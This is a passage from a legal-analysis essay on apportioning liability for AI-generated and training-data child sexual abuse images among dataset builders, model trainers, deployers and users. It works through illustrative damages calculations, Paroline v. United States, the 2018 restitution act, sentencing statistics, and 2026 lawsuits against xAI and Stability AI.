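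Modern US law is stricter. Under the Restatement (Second), another person's deliberate crime does not excuse a defendant who should have realised that its conduct would likely give someone the opportunity to commit it. Nor does the crime excuse a defendant for failing to take a precaution that was needed because of the danger of that crime. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord knew about earlier attacks and had let the building's security decline.

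Foreseeability alone does not make a company liable for misuse of its product. A manufacturer of kitchen knives can foresee stabbings, but it cannot make a useful knife that would prevent them. An AI deployer can block requests to undress people and suspend users who keep making them. Abuse is the ordinary use of a nudify app, so the user's act can hardly break the chain of causation. A general image service has a better defence when misuse is new and unexpected than when it continues after many complaints. Once Grok had begun to undress people in public posts, further requests of the same kind were plainly foreseeable.

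A court would have to judge the trainer of an open-weight model mainly by what the trainer knew at release. Trainers knew less in 2022 than they do now, after the audits and hotline reports. If an offender later trains the model on a known victim's pictures, that is a separate crime, and the victim's likeness comes from it. The original trainer might still be liable for failing to guard against such adaptation, but only if the victim shows that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented or reduced the harm.

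The dataset builder is furthest from the user's crime. Publishing links to abuse images creates an obvious danger that others will download them, so a trainer's copying is unlikely to excuse the builder. It is less clear that a builder should expect someone to use a model, years later, to make pictures of a person who was never in the dataset. The builder could therefore be liable to a victim whose images were in the dataset but not to one who appears only in the model's output.

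### Four ways to divide $1 million

Suppose a court finds a dataset builder, model trainer, app deployer and user all responsible for a victim's loss of $1 million. The user made sexual pictures of her in the deployer's app. The app ran a model that the trainer had trained partly on the builder's dataset. The inputs below are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear.

To divide the loss by causal contribution, assume that it would have been zero without either the user or the trainer. With only those two, the user would have run the model at home and caused a loss of $400,000. The app made the pictures easier to produce and share, which added $450,000. Abuse images in the dataset made them more realistic, which added $150,000. Shapley values split each amount equally among the parties it required:

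User = 400,000 ÷ 2 + 450,000 ÷ 3 + 150,000 ÷ 3 = $400,000

Trainer = 400,000 ÷ 2 + 450,000 ÷ 3 + 150,000 ÷ 3 = $400,000

Deployer = 450,000 ÷ 3 = $150,000

Builder = 150,000 ÷ 3 = $50,000

Under comparative fault, a jury might, for example, assign 70% of the blame to the user, 20% to the deployer, 8% to the trainer and 2% to the builder.

Market-share liability does not really apply, because the four parties did not sell competing versions of one product. To get a result anyway, we can assume that the deployer's subscriptions made up 75% of their combined sales and the trainer's licence fees 25%. The builder gave its dataset away, and the user sold nothing in this market.

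For benefit gained, assume the pictures earned the deployer $600 in profit, the trainer $200, and the user $200 from selling copies. These sums are far smaller than the loss, so they set only the proportions for dividing it.

| Basis of division | Builder | Trainer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | $50,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| Comparative fault | $20,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
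| Market share | $0 | $250,000 | $750,000 | $0 |
| Benefit gained | $0 | $200,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 |

The trainer owes between $80,000 and $400,000, although its conduct is the same in every row. The market-share result is the least defensible because the person who committed the crime owes nothing. That method was designed for cases where one product has several possible sources. It could reasonably divide the trainer's share among three trainers with interchangeable models if nobody knew which model the user chose.

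### Reasons for choosing a basis

Dividing damages by causal contribution is attractive because people pay only for what they did. But it makes the trainer pay as much as the user, who deliberately set out to make sexual pictures of the victim. It also relies on guesses about what would have happened without one of the parties. A supporter could accept both criticisms and use causation only to decide who must pay something, then use another measure to set the amounts.

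Comparative fault reflects the difference between carelessness and malice, but an especially cruel user can make a careless company look almost blameless, even when the company's job was to guard against such users. The Restatement (Third) addresses this through the rules on collection. A defendant that failed to protect someone from a specific deliberate wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. In the example, the victim could collect $900,000 from the deployer.

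Dividing liability by benefit reflects the idea that those who profit from an activity should bear its costs. Companies can also insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers, which was one of the Supreme Court of California's reasons for ruling for Sindell. But a careless nonprofit would pay nothing under this rule, and neither would a user who acts out of spite. Benefit makes more sense as a way to choose among companies already at fault than as a reason to hold them liable.

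An economist might ignore past shares and put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, so that this party has a reason to take the precaution next time. The California judges reasoned similarly that a drug's manufacturer is in the best position to find its defects. The cheapest precaution against copying known abuse images is probably a hash check by the builder or trainer. For pictures of strangers, it is more likely a block in the deployer's app, because the model could still make them after the dataset was cleaned.

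The user could have prevented the harm at no cost by not committing the crime, but the threat of damages does little to deter an anonymous user with no money. It is more useful to compare what prevention would cost the parties that will respond to that threat. A court should also avoid putting the whole loss on one company if several inexpensive precautions would work better together, because a builder that expects the deployer to pay for everything has less reason to scan its data.

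Complicity is a moral reason to hold someone responsible even if their help made no difference to the harm. The operator of a nudify app knowingly took part in the abuse, even if the user would otherwise have gone to another app. Likewise, someone who knowingly trained a model on a victim's abuse images isn't excused because other images would have taught the model the same thing. Knowledge and purpose limit this argument, which would otherwise also condemn the electricity company and the maker of the user's computer. Someone who supplies a general tool without knowing about the wrong is not complicit, though they may still have been careless.

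### When the user cannot pay

If the user has no money but the three organisations can pay, how much the victim recovers depends on whether liability is several or joint and several.

| Basis of division | Victim collects under several liability | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Comparative fault | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
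| Market share | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Benefit gained | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |

The choice matters most under comparative fault, which assigns most of the loss to the person least likely to pay. If the user doesn't pay, joint and several liability would require the organisations to cover the user's $700,000. If they split it in proportion to their own fault, the deployer would pay $666,667 in total, the trainer $266,667 and the builder $66,667. The victim could also demand the full $1 million from the builder, fifty times its share, and leave it to recover the rest from the others.

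Real claimants have faced losses on this scale. Mr Patterson, whose case the House of Lords decided together with Barker's, had worked for four employers that wrongly exposed him to asbestos. The two employers responsible for 83.22% of the period of exposure were insolvent, as were their insurers. If a court had divided liability among the employers by length of exposure, his family would have received about 17% of the damages.

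The usual argument for joint and several liability is that a wrongdoer, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the risk that another wrongdoer cannot pay. Lord Hoffmann accepted this for people who *did* cause the harm. He thought the argument much weaker for those who only *may* have caused it, so in *Barker* he preferred to divide liability. His distinction would favour several liability for a trainer whose use of abuse images only made a picture more likely, and joint and several liability for an app operator whose service certainly produced it.

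US law varies by state. Keren-Paz and Wright note that many legislatures have replaced joint and several liability with several liability for some or most cases, after campaigns funded by defendants' interests. Joint and several liability generally still applies to people who acted together or intended the harm. A victim may therefore recover far more if she can prove that a deployer knowingly helped the user than if she can prove only that it was careless.

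Keren-Paz and Wright reject both full liability and purely proportional liability for crimes with very many offenders. Full liability would treat a peripheral offender like the person who started the abuse, and would leave that offender little chance of recovering money from the others. Purely proportional shares would be tiny, and the victim might spend decades collecting them. Keren-Paz and Wright also argue that the victim's distress is already serious with one offender and severe with a modest number, after which each additional offender adds less.

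Wright and Keren-Paz propose an amount between an equal share and the full loss, based on the harm that the defendant would have caused alone or, preferably, with only a few others. Suppose 500 users each post a fake sexual picture of the same woman, causing a loss of $1 million. Equal shares would be $2,000 each. If any five of the users would have caused a loss of $500,000, a court could instead charge each defendant $100,000, and she would need to collect from only ten of them to recover her full loss. Wright would let courts set the amount case by case. Keren-Paz prefers a flat sum, like the £15,000 that the House of Lords awarded for the loss of autonomy in having an unwanted child. Both methods involve some guesswork, as does any attempt to work out one offender's exact share of a person's distress.

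Their proposal concerns people who view abuse images or knowingly buy sex from trafficking victims. A large AI company is different because it may have contributed to many victims' losses and be able to pay substantial damages to each. But even a large company can run out of money. If a deployer's app produced pictures of thousands of people, the first few to win full compensation could leave too little for the rest.

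## Restitution for victims whose images are widely shared

US criminal courts have had to divide one victim's loss among thousands of offenders who mostly had no contact with each other. Since 1994, federal law has required people convicted of child exploitation offences to pay restitution to their victims. Judges almost never ordered people who had only possessed images to pay until a lawyer, James Marsh, began requesting restitution in hundreds of cases. Bhatty writes in *Navigating Paroline's Wake* that this campaign began in 2008 with one client, a 19-year-old known in court as Amy.

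### Two images and a claim for $3.4 million

Amy's uncle abused her when she was eight and nine and made images of the abuse. A court sent him to prison and ordered him to pay about $6,000. By the end of a course of therapy in 1999, her therapist had noted that she was "back to normal". She began to struggle again as a teenager, and at 17 she learned that people were trading the images online. Thousands of people have possessed them.

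Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty in Texas in 2009 to possessing between 150 and 300 abuse images, two of which showed Amy. She asked the court to make him pay close to $3.4 million, including nearly $3 million for lost income and about $500,000 for future treatment and counselling. Both sides agreed that she did not know who Paroline was and that none of her losses came from knowing about him in particular.

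The statute required judges to order "the full amount of the victim's losses", but it also referred to losses that were the "proximate result" of the offence. The trial judge awarded nothing because prosecutors could not show which losses Amy would have avoided if Paroline had never had the images. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held instead that every possessor owed Amy her entire loss from the trade in her images, although other appeals courts had read the statute more narrowly.

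In the Supreme Court's *Paroline v. United States* (2014), five of the nine judges rejected both results.

### Neither nothing nor everything

Justice Kennedy's majority opinion held that a defendant owes restitution only for losses that his offence proximately caused. Amy's therapy costs and lost income easily met this test because they are a direct and foreseeable result of people viewing her images.

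It was much harder to show that Paroline had caused any of the loss in fact. Thousands of others would have viewed the images even if he had not, so he was not a but-for cause. The but-for test would have established causation for Amy's uncle, or for whoever first distributed the images, but it would excuse nearly everyone who came later.

Amy and the government therefore relied on aggregate causation. The majority accepted the principle behind it, because without it a person could recover nothing merely because many wrongdoers had hurt her instead of one. But it called the doctrine a legal fiction and refused to use it to hold one possessor liable for Amy's whole loss. That would make him pay for the acts of perhaps tens of thousands of strangers, and federal law gave him no clear right to recover contribution from them. Kennedy suggested that such a large order might violate the constitutional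 ban on excessive fines. He also accepted the government's argument that if Amy could collect her whole loss from a few wealthy possessors, the rest would pay nothing and might go on thinking that their crime had no victim.

Awarding nothing would send offenders the same message and leave Amy without compensation. The majority therefore told judges to order an amount that matches "the defendant's relative role in the causal process" behind the victim's losses. For someone like Paroline, the amount should be neither severe nor token.

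To set the amount of restitution, a judge can start with the victim's total loss from the continuing trade in her images. The judge can then consider how many people courts have already convicted of contributing to that loss, how many more they will probably convict, and how many offenders there are in total, including those the police never catch. The judge can also consider whether the defendant copied or distributed the victim's images, whether he had any connection to their production, how many of them he possessed, and anything else that bears on his causal role.

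The majority gave no formula and did not say what Paroline should pay. This is a serious weakness. The total number of offenders can be a hundred or more times the number convicted, so a judge's choice between the two figures may affect the award more than anything the defendant did. Bhatty quotes a federal judge in New York who doubted that such estimates could be "more than a wild guess".

The majority also left open how to separate the loss caused by the trade from the loss caused by the original abuse. Amy's records made that easier than usual because they showed her recovering before she learned of the trade. The losses could not be separated this way for a survivor who learned about both at once, or who never recovered from the abuse.

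### The dissents

Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, would have awarded nothing. He thought Amy deserved restitution but that the statute Congress wrote could not provide it. Prosecutors had to prove how much of her loss resulted from this defendant's offence, which nobody could know. Leaving aside the orders for her full loss, trial courts had awarded Amy between $50 and $530,000, mostly $5,000 or less, and he saw no principled way to choose among those figures. He also objected to counting only offenders the police had caught. He thought a fair estimate of Paroline's share would compare him with everyone who contributed to the harm, and Amy's own lawyers had put that share at one in 71,000, or $47.

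Justice Sotomayor would have ordered Paroline to pay for all of Amy's losses, because she read "full amount" literally. Nobody could say that he had caused, for example, five extra minutes of therapy, so she considered the loss indivisible, and tort law traditionally makes each person who intentionally contributes to an indivisible injury liable for all of it. She also regarded possessors as acting in concert, since they knowingly take part in a common market. To keep the result fair, she would have used payment schedules. Amy's expert had projected her losses over 60 years, which comes to about $56,000 a year. A wealthy defendant could pay that amount each year, and payments from other offenders would reduce his total.

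Roberts was right that a judge applying the guideposts is not really measuring anything. Kennedy's best reply was that judges use similar discretion whenever they choose a sentence, and that a rough award serves victims better than none. Sotomayor's solution would have helped victims most when at least one defendant was rich. But Bhatty found that in the five years before the decision, judges waived the recommended fine in 92% of these cases because of the defendant's finances.

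### What Congress changed in 2018

Congress responded with the Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act, which became law in December 2018. Its restitution rules, now in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, apply to "trafficking in child pornography", which for this purpose includes simple possession.

A judge must first determine the victim's full loss from all trafficking in her images, including losses she can reasonably expect in future. The judge then orders the defendant to pay an amount that reflects his "relative role in the causal process that underlies the victim's losses", but never less than $3,000. Congress wrote in its findings that it wanted an aggregate causation standard, but in the operative rule it kept the majority's test almost word for word and added a minimum. People convicted of producing the images owe the victim's full loss.

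The Act also caps a victim's total recovery at her full loss. If courts have reached different figures for that loss, the highest one in a final order applies. Once she has received that amount, defendants who still owe her restitution no longer have to pay. The Act does not provide refunds, so a defendant who paid promptly may end up paying more than one who delayed.

Judges still use the guideposts, though they are not in the Act. In *United States v. Mendoza* (2026), the Fifth Circuit listed them in full when it reviewed an order for $94,000 in restitution to fourteen victims. It upheld the awards to eleven victims and sent the other three awards back to the trial court.

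The $3,000 minimum makes it easier for a victim to recover something. In 2025 the Eleventh Circuit upheld an award of that amount over a defendant's objection that the victim's request was not specific enough. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Lenorovitz* (2026), a defendant did not dispute the $3,000. He challenged only another $1,000 for the victim's legal fees, and lost. The victim's lawyer had written to the court describing her work on his case, the total hours she expected to spend on it and her hourly rate.

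The Act created a reserve fund that makes a single fixed payment to victims who would rather not pursue one offender after another. The payment started at $35,000 and rises with inflation. The Department of Justice's *Defined Monetary Assistance Victims Reserve* lists it as $45,969 for 2026. The $3,000 minimum does not rise with inflation. If it had grown at the same rate, it would now be about $3,940.

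A victim can receive the payment only if a federal court has convicted someone of trafficking in her images and orders the fund to pay her. She is ineligible if she has received the payment before or has already collected more than its current value in restitution. A victim who has received sixteen minimum restitution awards in full therefore does not qualify, even if her losses run into millions. If a victim takes the payment and later seeks restitution, the court deducts it from her losses. Her lawyer may keep at most 15% of the payment.

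The reserve's money comes from donations and from payments that judges order convicted offenders to make. At 2018 prices, a judge can order up to $17,000 for possession, $35,000 for other trafficking and $50,000 for production. An offender's money goes to restitution for his own victims before it goes to the reserve, so the reserve collects little from offenders who cannot pay their victims.

### Whether *Ellingburg* changes this

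Holsey Ellingburg robbed a bank in 1995. The next year, Congress passed the Mandatory Victims Restitution Act, and a court ordered him to pay $7,567.25 in restitution under it. In *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously held that restitution under the Act is criminal punishment, so the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment applies to it. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether his order broke the ban.

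The ruling did not concern abuse images, but it probably also applies to restitution for them. Courts issue and enforce those orders the same way as orders under the 1996 Act, and the judges cited *Paroline* as support. The immediate effect is small. Someone who committed his offence before December 2018 has a stronger argument against the $3,000 minimum, but Congress had already said the old rules should apply to such people. The Congressional Research Service's *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026) concludes that the decision raises no doubt about orders for crimes committed after a restitution law took effect.

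Howard and Grewal (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds That Restitution Is a Criminal Penalty*, expect the ruling to lead to new constitutional arguments, including one based on *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000). Under that decision, a jury must find any fact, other than an earlier conviction, that raises a sentence above the legal maximum. If courts applied it to restitution, prosecutors might have to prove a victim's losses to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Defendants could cite the Fifth Circuit, which holds that a restitution order made without a finding on causation "necessarily exceeds the statutory maximum".

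### One loss under different rules

The choice of rule greatly affects how much the victim recovers and how much each defendant pays. Amy's loss was $3.4 million, and her lawyers estimated that there were 71,000 offenders. Suppose courts eventually convict 500 of them.

An equal share for everyone who contributed is

$3,400,000 ÷ 71,000 = $47.89.

If all 500 convicted offenders paid that much, Amy would receive about $24,000, less than 1% of her loss. Dividing her loss among the 500 instead would cover all of it, at $6,800 each. As Roberts objected, this makes convicted offenders pay for those who were never caught, but a criminal court can collect only from people who have been convicted.

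The other guideposts allow a judge to distinguish among the 500. Suppose 400 of them only possessed the images and 100 also distributed them, and that the judge treats a distributor's role as six times as large. Each possessor then owes $3,400 and each distributor $20,400:

400 × $3,400 + 100 × $20,400 = $3,400,000.

The factor of six is made up, and a real judge would have no better way of choosing it.

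| Rule | What a possessor like Paroline owes | What Amy receives if all 500 pay |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share among all 71,000 offenders | $47.89 | About $24,000 |
| Equal share among the 500 convicted | $6,800 | $3.4 million |
| Guideposts, with more weight on distribution | $3,400 | $3.4 million |
| Statutory minimum for everyone | $3,000 | $1.5 million |
| Full liability for each offender | Up to $3.4 million | $3.4 million |

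At the statutory minimum, Amy would need full payment from 1,134 defendants to recover her loss. To cover losses of $56,000 a year, she would need 19 such payments every year for 60 years. The reserve's single payment would cover less than ten months of those losses.

The minimum has the opposite effect when the loss is small. Ten minimum payments cover a victim's loss of $30,000. The first ten offenders to pay then bear the entire loss, and because of the cap, an eleventh who did the same thing pays her nothing.

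### What courts have ordered

Bhatty studied federal sentencing records from October 2009 to September 2014, which include about 8,100 cases before *Paroline* and 853 after. The amounts below are the total each defendant owed to all his victims, so an individual victim often received less.

| | Before *Paroline* | After *Paroline* |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with no restitution | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| Smallest order | $60 | $56 |
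| Largest order | $5,406,463 | $976,418 |
| Median order for possession | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Median order for distribution | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Median order for production | $3,434 | $6,000 |

Judges' refusals account for few of the cases without restitution. In a random sample of 100 later cases without it, no victim had asked for restitution in 62, no victim had been identified in 10, and the victims who asked had already been paid in full in 6. Judges postponed the question in 20 cases and found no causal link between the offence and the loss in 2.

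Victims have good reasons not to seek restitution. To claim it from each new defendant, a victim has to let the authorities keep notifying her of cases that involve her images, and she may spend years documenting the same losses for a few hundred dollars at a time. Bhatty argued that this process can harm victims and proposed a fund that would pay them whether or not they took part in a prosecution. The reserve that Congress later created is narrower, because a victim still has to apply and a court has to link her to a convicted defendant.

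Judges who did award restitution disagreed about how to calculate it. Bhatty read 64 opinions from before *Paroline* in which judges ordered payment. In 24, the judge chose an amount that seemed reasonable. Sixteen judges divided the request by the number of people convicted so far, and eight awarded everything the victim asked for. Another eight started from the $150,000 minimum in Masha's Law, the statute that lets victims sue offenders for damages. The rest awarded a nominal sum or averaged earlier awards.

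The guideposts did not make awards much more consistent at first. Bhatty found only 18 trial court opinions that cited *Paroline* when awarding restitution. Judges still most often divided the victim's losses, but by very different numbers. A Nebraska judge halved the victims' losses to isolate the effect of trafficking, then divided by an estimated 10,000 offenders and awarded five victims between $18 and $1,910 each. A Montana judge divided by the number of earlier restitution orders, added legal fees and awarded a single victim $29,859. Across the wider set of cases, defendants who had more images or had distributed them did not tend to pay more.

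Bhatty's study covers only the five months after *Paroline*, and the share of cases with an award rose by two-thirds even in that time, so its conclusion that the decision made almost no difference is too strong. The Heritage Foundation's *Taking Child Pornography Seriously by Improving Restitution for Victims* is harsher, arguing that the decision made restitution more complicated and arbitrary. Awards did remain arbitrary, but Bhatty's figures show fewer extreme ones after the decision than before.

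Judges order restitution far more often now. In fiscal year 2025, they ordered it in 969 of 1,432 child pornography cases, or 68%, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Fine and Restitution by Type of Crime*. Those figures exclude production cases, which now count as sexual abuse according to the Commission's *2025 Sourcebook*, so the fairest comparison is with Bhatty's possession and distribution cases alone. Judges ordered restitution in about 12% of those before *Paroline* and 20% just after it. The 2018 Act probably explains part of the later rise, but the totals don't show how much of it came from more victims asking for restitution.

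The amounts have grown too. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports a median order of $20,500, a mean of $33,731 and a total of $26.4 million for the 782 cases in 2025 with a recorded figure. The median would cover the minimum award for nearly seven victims, so much of the increase may come from more victims claiming per case rather than larger awards per victim. Some judges award well above the minimum. The $94,000 order in *Mendoza* averages about $6,700 per victim, and the $25,000 order under appeal in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Wien* (2026) averages about $8,300 for each of three victims.

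### Orders that offenders cannot pay

These are the amounts judges ordered, and victims may collect much less. In *United States v. Buzzell* (2025), a federal judge in the Western District of Washington ordered a man to pay $57,500, including $3,000 to each of several victims. The judge found that he had no money and limited his payments in prison to $25 every three months. If the victims share each payment in proportion to their awards, one with a $3,000 award receives about $1.30 of it. At $25 every three months, he would need 575 years to pay the full amount, though he may pay more after his release.

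Bhatty cites an earlier Sentencing Commission report in which 72% of federal child pornography defendants had net assets of $10,000 or less when they were convicted. A judge cannot refuse restitution because a defendant is poor, so victims will probably never receive the money awarded in many orders.

The reserve was supposed to help with this, but the government didn't announce a way to apply until November 2024, almost six years after the Act, according to the Office for Victims of Crime's *One-Time Payment for Eligible Victims of Federal Child Pornography Crimes* (2024). A federal budget record in OpenOMB's *Crime Victims Fund and 1 other account* shows $10 million set aside for the reserve, enough for 217 payments at the 2026 rate. That would cover fewer than 2% of the 13,200 victims in NCMEC's database, though many of them may not qualify or want to apply.

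Large AI companies could pay restitution that most people who possess abuse images cannot afford. A survivor might therefore collect more from one company that owed a small share than from hundreds of convicted offenders, which gives her a practical reason to argue that the reasoning in *Paroline* also applies to companies that train models on these images.

### From possessors to trainers

The restitution statute is little use against a company that prosecutors have not charged, because a judge can order restitution only after a conviction and a victim cannot start the criminal case herself. Payment from the reserve also depends on a conviction. Criminal possession generally requires knowledge, which a company that copied billions of pictures for training without looking at them may not have had.

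A company convicted over images in its training data could owe a large total in restitution, because the $3,000 minimum applies separately to each victim. The guideposts point towards a small share for any one victim when the defendant had few images of her. But if 500 identified victims claimed, the company would owe at least $1.5 million, even if it had used only one picture of each.

Without a conviction, a victim would have to persuade a civil court to adopt the reasoning in *Paroline*. The case interprets a criminal statute and does not bind a court deciding a tort claim against whoever trained a model. But its central principle comes from tort law. The majority reasoned that a victim should not lose her claim just because many people wronged her and none of them was a but-for cause. A survivor whose images several companies copied is in that position.

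Other parts of the Paroline opinion would also help a survivor. Amy recovered restitution without knowing who Paroline was, so a survivor should not have to show that she suffered because of one particular company. A trainer that downloads an abuse image reproduces it, and reproduction is one of the Court's guideposts for setting restitution. A dataset builder that publishes links to abuse images may have an even larger role. The majority treated distributors as more responsible than possessors because one distributor can lead to hundreds or thousands of further viewings, and a public list of links can do the same. The majority's worry about ruining an individual offender also has less force when the defendant is a large company, especially if the court lets the company seek contribution from others who are liable.

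The strongest argument against extending the reasoning is that Paroline knew he had abuse images. The majority wanted to compensate victims and make offenders face the harm they do, and for both aims it assumed that the people paying were criminals. Sotomayor relied on this even more in arguing for full liability. She argued that the morally culpable possessor should bear the risk that other offenders do not pay, and she left open who should bear it when the defendant was merely negligent. Her opinion therefore gives a victim little support for collecting the whole loss from a careless trainer, but more if the trainer kept the images after receiving a warning or a hash match.

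The injury from AI training may differ too. Amy's losses came from knowing that people were looking at her images. A model can be trained on a picture without anyone seeing it, and the trainer may delete its copy afterwards. Survivors may find this just as violating, but there is little evidence on how they react to AI training. A survivor would need to show that the training added to her loss, for example through therapy she sought after learning of it.

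If she can show that, the court must decide whom to divide the loss among. Suppose she spends $20,000 on therapy because 20 companies trained on her images. Each company's equal share is $1,000. If the court instead treats training as one more part of the trade in Amy's example, each company's equal share of the $3.4 million is about $48. The first calculation makes more sense, because the people who viewed her images years earlier did not cause the new therapy bill. Under it, a company's share need not be trivial just because thousands of other people have wronged the same victim.

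*Paroline* is much less useful for images that a model generates. The majority relaxed the proof of how much a defendant had contributed, but it assumed that he had contributed, since he had possessed Amy's images and the trade in them caused her loss. When a user makes a sexual image of someone who was never in the training data, it is uncertain whether the abuse images contributed at all. A judge would have to decide that the trainer played a role in that harm before deciding how large that role was relative to others'. For new images of a known victim, the user or whoever adapted the model to her likeness resembles the defendant in *Paroline* more closely than the trainer does. If a court convicted that person of a listed production offence, the victim could claim her full loss from the offence rather than a share.

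A fairly narrow extension is therefore easiest to defend. A civil court could make a company that wrongfully copied a survivor's images for training pay a meaningful share of the loss she can connect to training, without asking her to prove what she would have suffered if that company had not taken part. Congress could also enact this rule, but after *Ellingburg* it could not use a criminal penalty to reach past training. The Congressional Research Service notes that the judges left room for civil restitution laws, so a civil scheme would have a better chance of covering models that companies have already trained.

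## Lawsuits against AI companies and platforms

A victim can sue an AI company for money without waiting for a prosecutor to act. Masha's Law, 18 U.S.C. § 2255, lets a person sue if someone committed a listed federal child exploitation crime against her while she was a minor and it injured her. She can claim either her actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus her legal fees. If she chooses the fixed sum, the court does not have to calculate her losses, the issue that divided the judges in *Paroline*. The standard of proof is also lower than in a criminal case. But she must still prove that the defendant committed the crime, and the relevant crimes require that the defendant acted knowingly.

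Victims brought three sets of claims under this law against AI companies in 2026, all in federal court in northern California. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side. A judge normally assumes that its factual allegations are true when first deciding whether a case can go ahead, so a plaintiff who gets past that stage has not yet proved them.

### Ordinary photographs and Grok

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI on 16 March 2026. Their lawyers' *Class Action Complaint* (Martin, Chalos and colleagues, 2026) alleges that someone one of the girls trusted collected ordinary photographs of them, including a yearbook portrait, and used a phone app to turn the photographs into sexual images. He allegedly did the same to at least 18 other girls and traded images of one plaintiff online for sexual images of other minors. Police arrested him in late December 2025. The plaintiffs want to represent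 everyone in the United States whose childhood pictures Grok altered in this way, a group they estimate to be in the thousands.

The plaintiffs make thirteen claims, all against xAI. In three, brought under Masha's Law, they accuse the company of knowingly producing, distributing and possessing CSAM. The federal definition of CSAM includes pictures altered to make an identifiable minor appear to take part in sexual conduct, so it does not matter that the original photographs were innocent. A fourth claim is under the Trafficking Victims Protection Act, which lets victims sue people who knowingly profit from sex trafficking. The other nine are state-law claims, including defective design, negligence, public nuisance and commercial use of the girls' likenesses.

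The offender did not use Grok directly. The plaintiffs say his app bought access to it, and that xAI runs the model on its own servers even for other companies' customers. If so, xAI's machines made the images, stored them and sent them out. Martin and colleagues argue much of this "on information and belief", which means a plaintiff has reason to believe something but cannot yet prove it. Their most concrete reason is that police told one girl's mother that the app used xAI's technology.

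The plaintiffs argue that a model that can depict both children and adult sexual content can combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images, and that xAI's leaders knew this. The experiments with children in glasses give some support to the first claim. The plaintiffs also claim that a company can prevent such images only by blocking all sexual content, which is too strong. A company could refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph and still allow fictional adult scenes, although some requests would get past the filter.

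They also accuse xAI of using none of the industry's standard safeguards, though they acknowledge that the company instructed Grok in writing to avoid CSAM. In other published instructions, which are more damaging, xAI told Grok to assume good intent and that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily mean someone is under age.

The dates make it harder for these three plaintiffs to prove what xAI knew. The offender made the images between late July 2025, when xAI released Grok Imagine, and his arrest in December. Much of the evidence about xAI's knowledge comes from the following weeks. Grok's flood of public images began at the end of December, and in January a researcher reviewed 800 archived Grok Imagine links and judged that almost 10% appeared to contain CSAM. For the earlier months, the plaintiffs rely mainly on xAI's promotion of a "spicy" mode and on a campaign group's warning about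 a sexualised chatbot character. These facts show that xAI chose to allow sexual content, but they are weaker evidence that it knew users were making CSAM. Class members whose images date from January have a stronger case.

The plaintiffs have themselves become known victims. NCMEC holds digital fingerprints of the AI-generated files and will notify the plaintiffs whenever the files appear in a criminal case.

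### Stability AI joins the case

On 14 July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers filed an expanded complaint that added two plaintiffs and named Stability AI as a defendant, according to Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. Both new plaintiffs say that men used Grok itself to make the images. One is a woman whose relative allegedly made about 7,000 sexual images from a single photograph taken when she was 11.

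Her case shows how much depends on what the $150,000 in Masha's Law is for. In the March complaint, the lawyers described it in one paragraph as a sum per victim and then asked for it per violation. If each image is a separate violation, she could claim

7,000 × $150,000 = $1.05 billion.

If the law allows one sum per victim, she could claim $150,000. That reading is more natural, because the statute offers the fixed sum as an alternative to a person's actual damages.

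The claims against Stability AI concern the app in the Tennessee case. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) quotes a new allegation that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". In March the same plaintiffs had said it relied on Grok. Both statements may be true, since an app can offer several models, but the change shows how hard it is for a victim to learn which company's model made a picture. If the app's records don't show which company's model was used, and both companies acted wrongfully, the plaintiffs might ask the court to treat the companies like the two hunters in *Summers v. Tice*.

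The plaintiffs blame Stability AI for its choice of training data, for publishing its models' weights without adequate safeguards, and for later weakening the safeguards it had. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports their allegation that the company released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that it had trained the model on CSAM. Knowledge will be hard to prove because Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, more than a year before the LAION-5B audit, and the earlier warnings are better evidence of negligence. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case over any affected model that Stability AI continued to offer after the audit.

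Plaintiffs would also have to show that the abuse images in the training data contributed to the harm. CyberScoop describes a theory that these images made it easier for other developers to adapt Stable Diffusion for abuse, but no published experiment has measured such an effect. If an app was built on version 1.5, Stability AI would have an additional defence, because the company says that Runway released that version.

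The allegation about weakened safeguards avoids most of these problems. Stability AI said in November 2022 that it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2, and some users complained of censorship. Michigan Public cites research that found version 2 much less popular than the models before and after it, and a later model more likely to produce sexual images. The plaintiffs say the company gave up a safer design to win users back. In a product liability case, a manufacturer's earlier, safer design is good evidence that it could have made the product safer.

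Stability AI could reply that people still generated explicit pictures with version 2, and that anyone with the weights can retrain the model. The plaintiffs would need evidence that the stronger filter would have stopped this app, or at least made the images harder to produce. Stability AI said publicly that it had robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong", but this does not answer the allegation about its training data.

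### A known victim and Grok's training data

On 26 August 2026 a survivor whose abuse images have circulated for about twenty years filed a separate class action against xAI. She seeks damages under Masha's Law and a court order for xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds, according to AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). She accuses xAI of training Grok on the original images and of using Grok to generate new ones of her. Unlike in the Tennessee case, the original images were already CSAM (Irish Examiner, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos of*).

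CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train* reports how one victim connects images of her abuse to Grok's training. xAI's terms treat posts on X as training material, and people have found abuse images of her on X, so she concludes that xAI probably included them in its training data along with everything else. The evidence for some steps in her argument is much better than for others.

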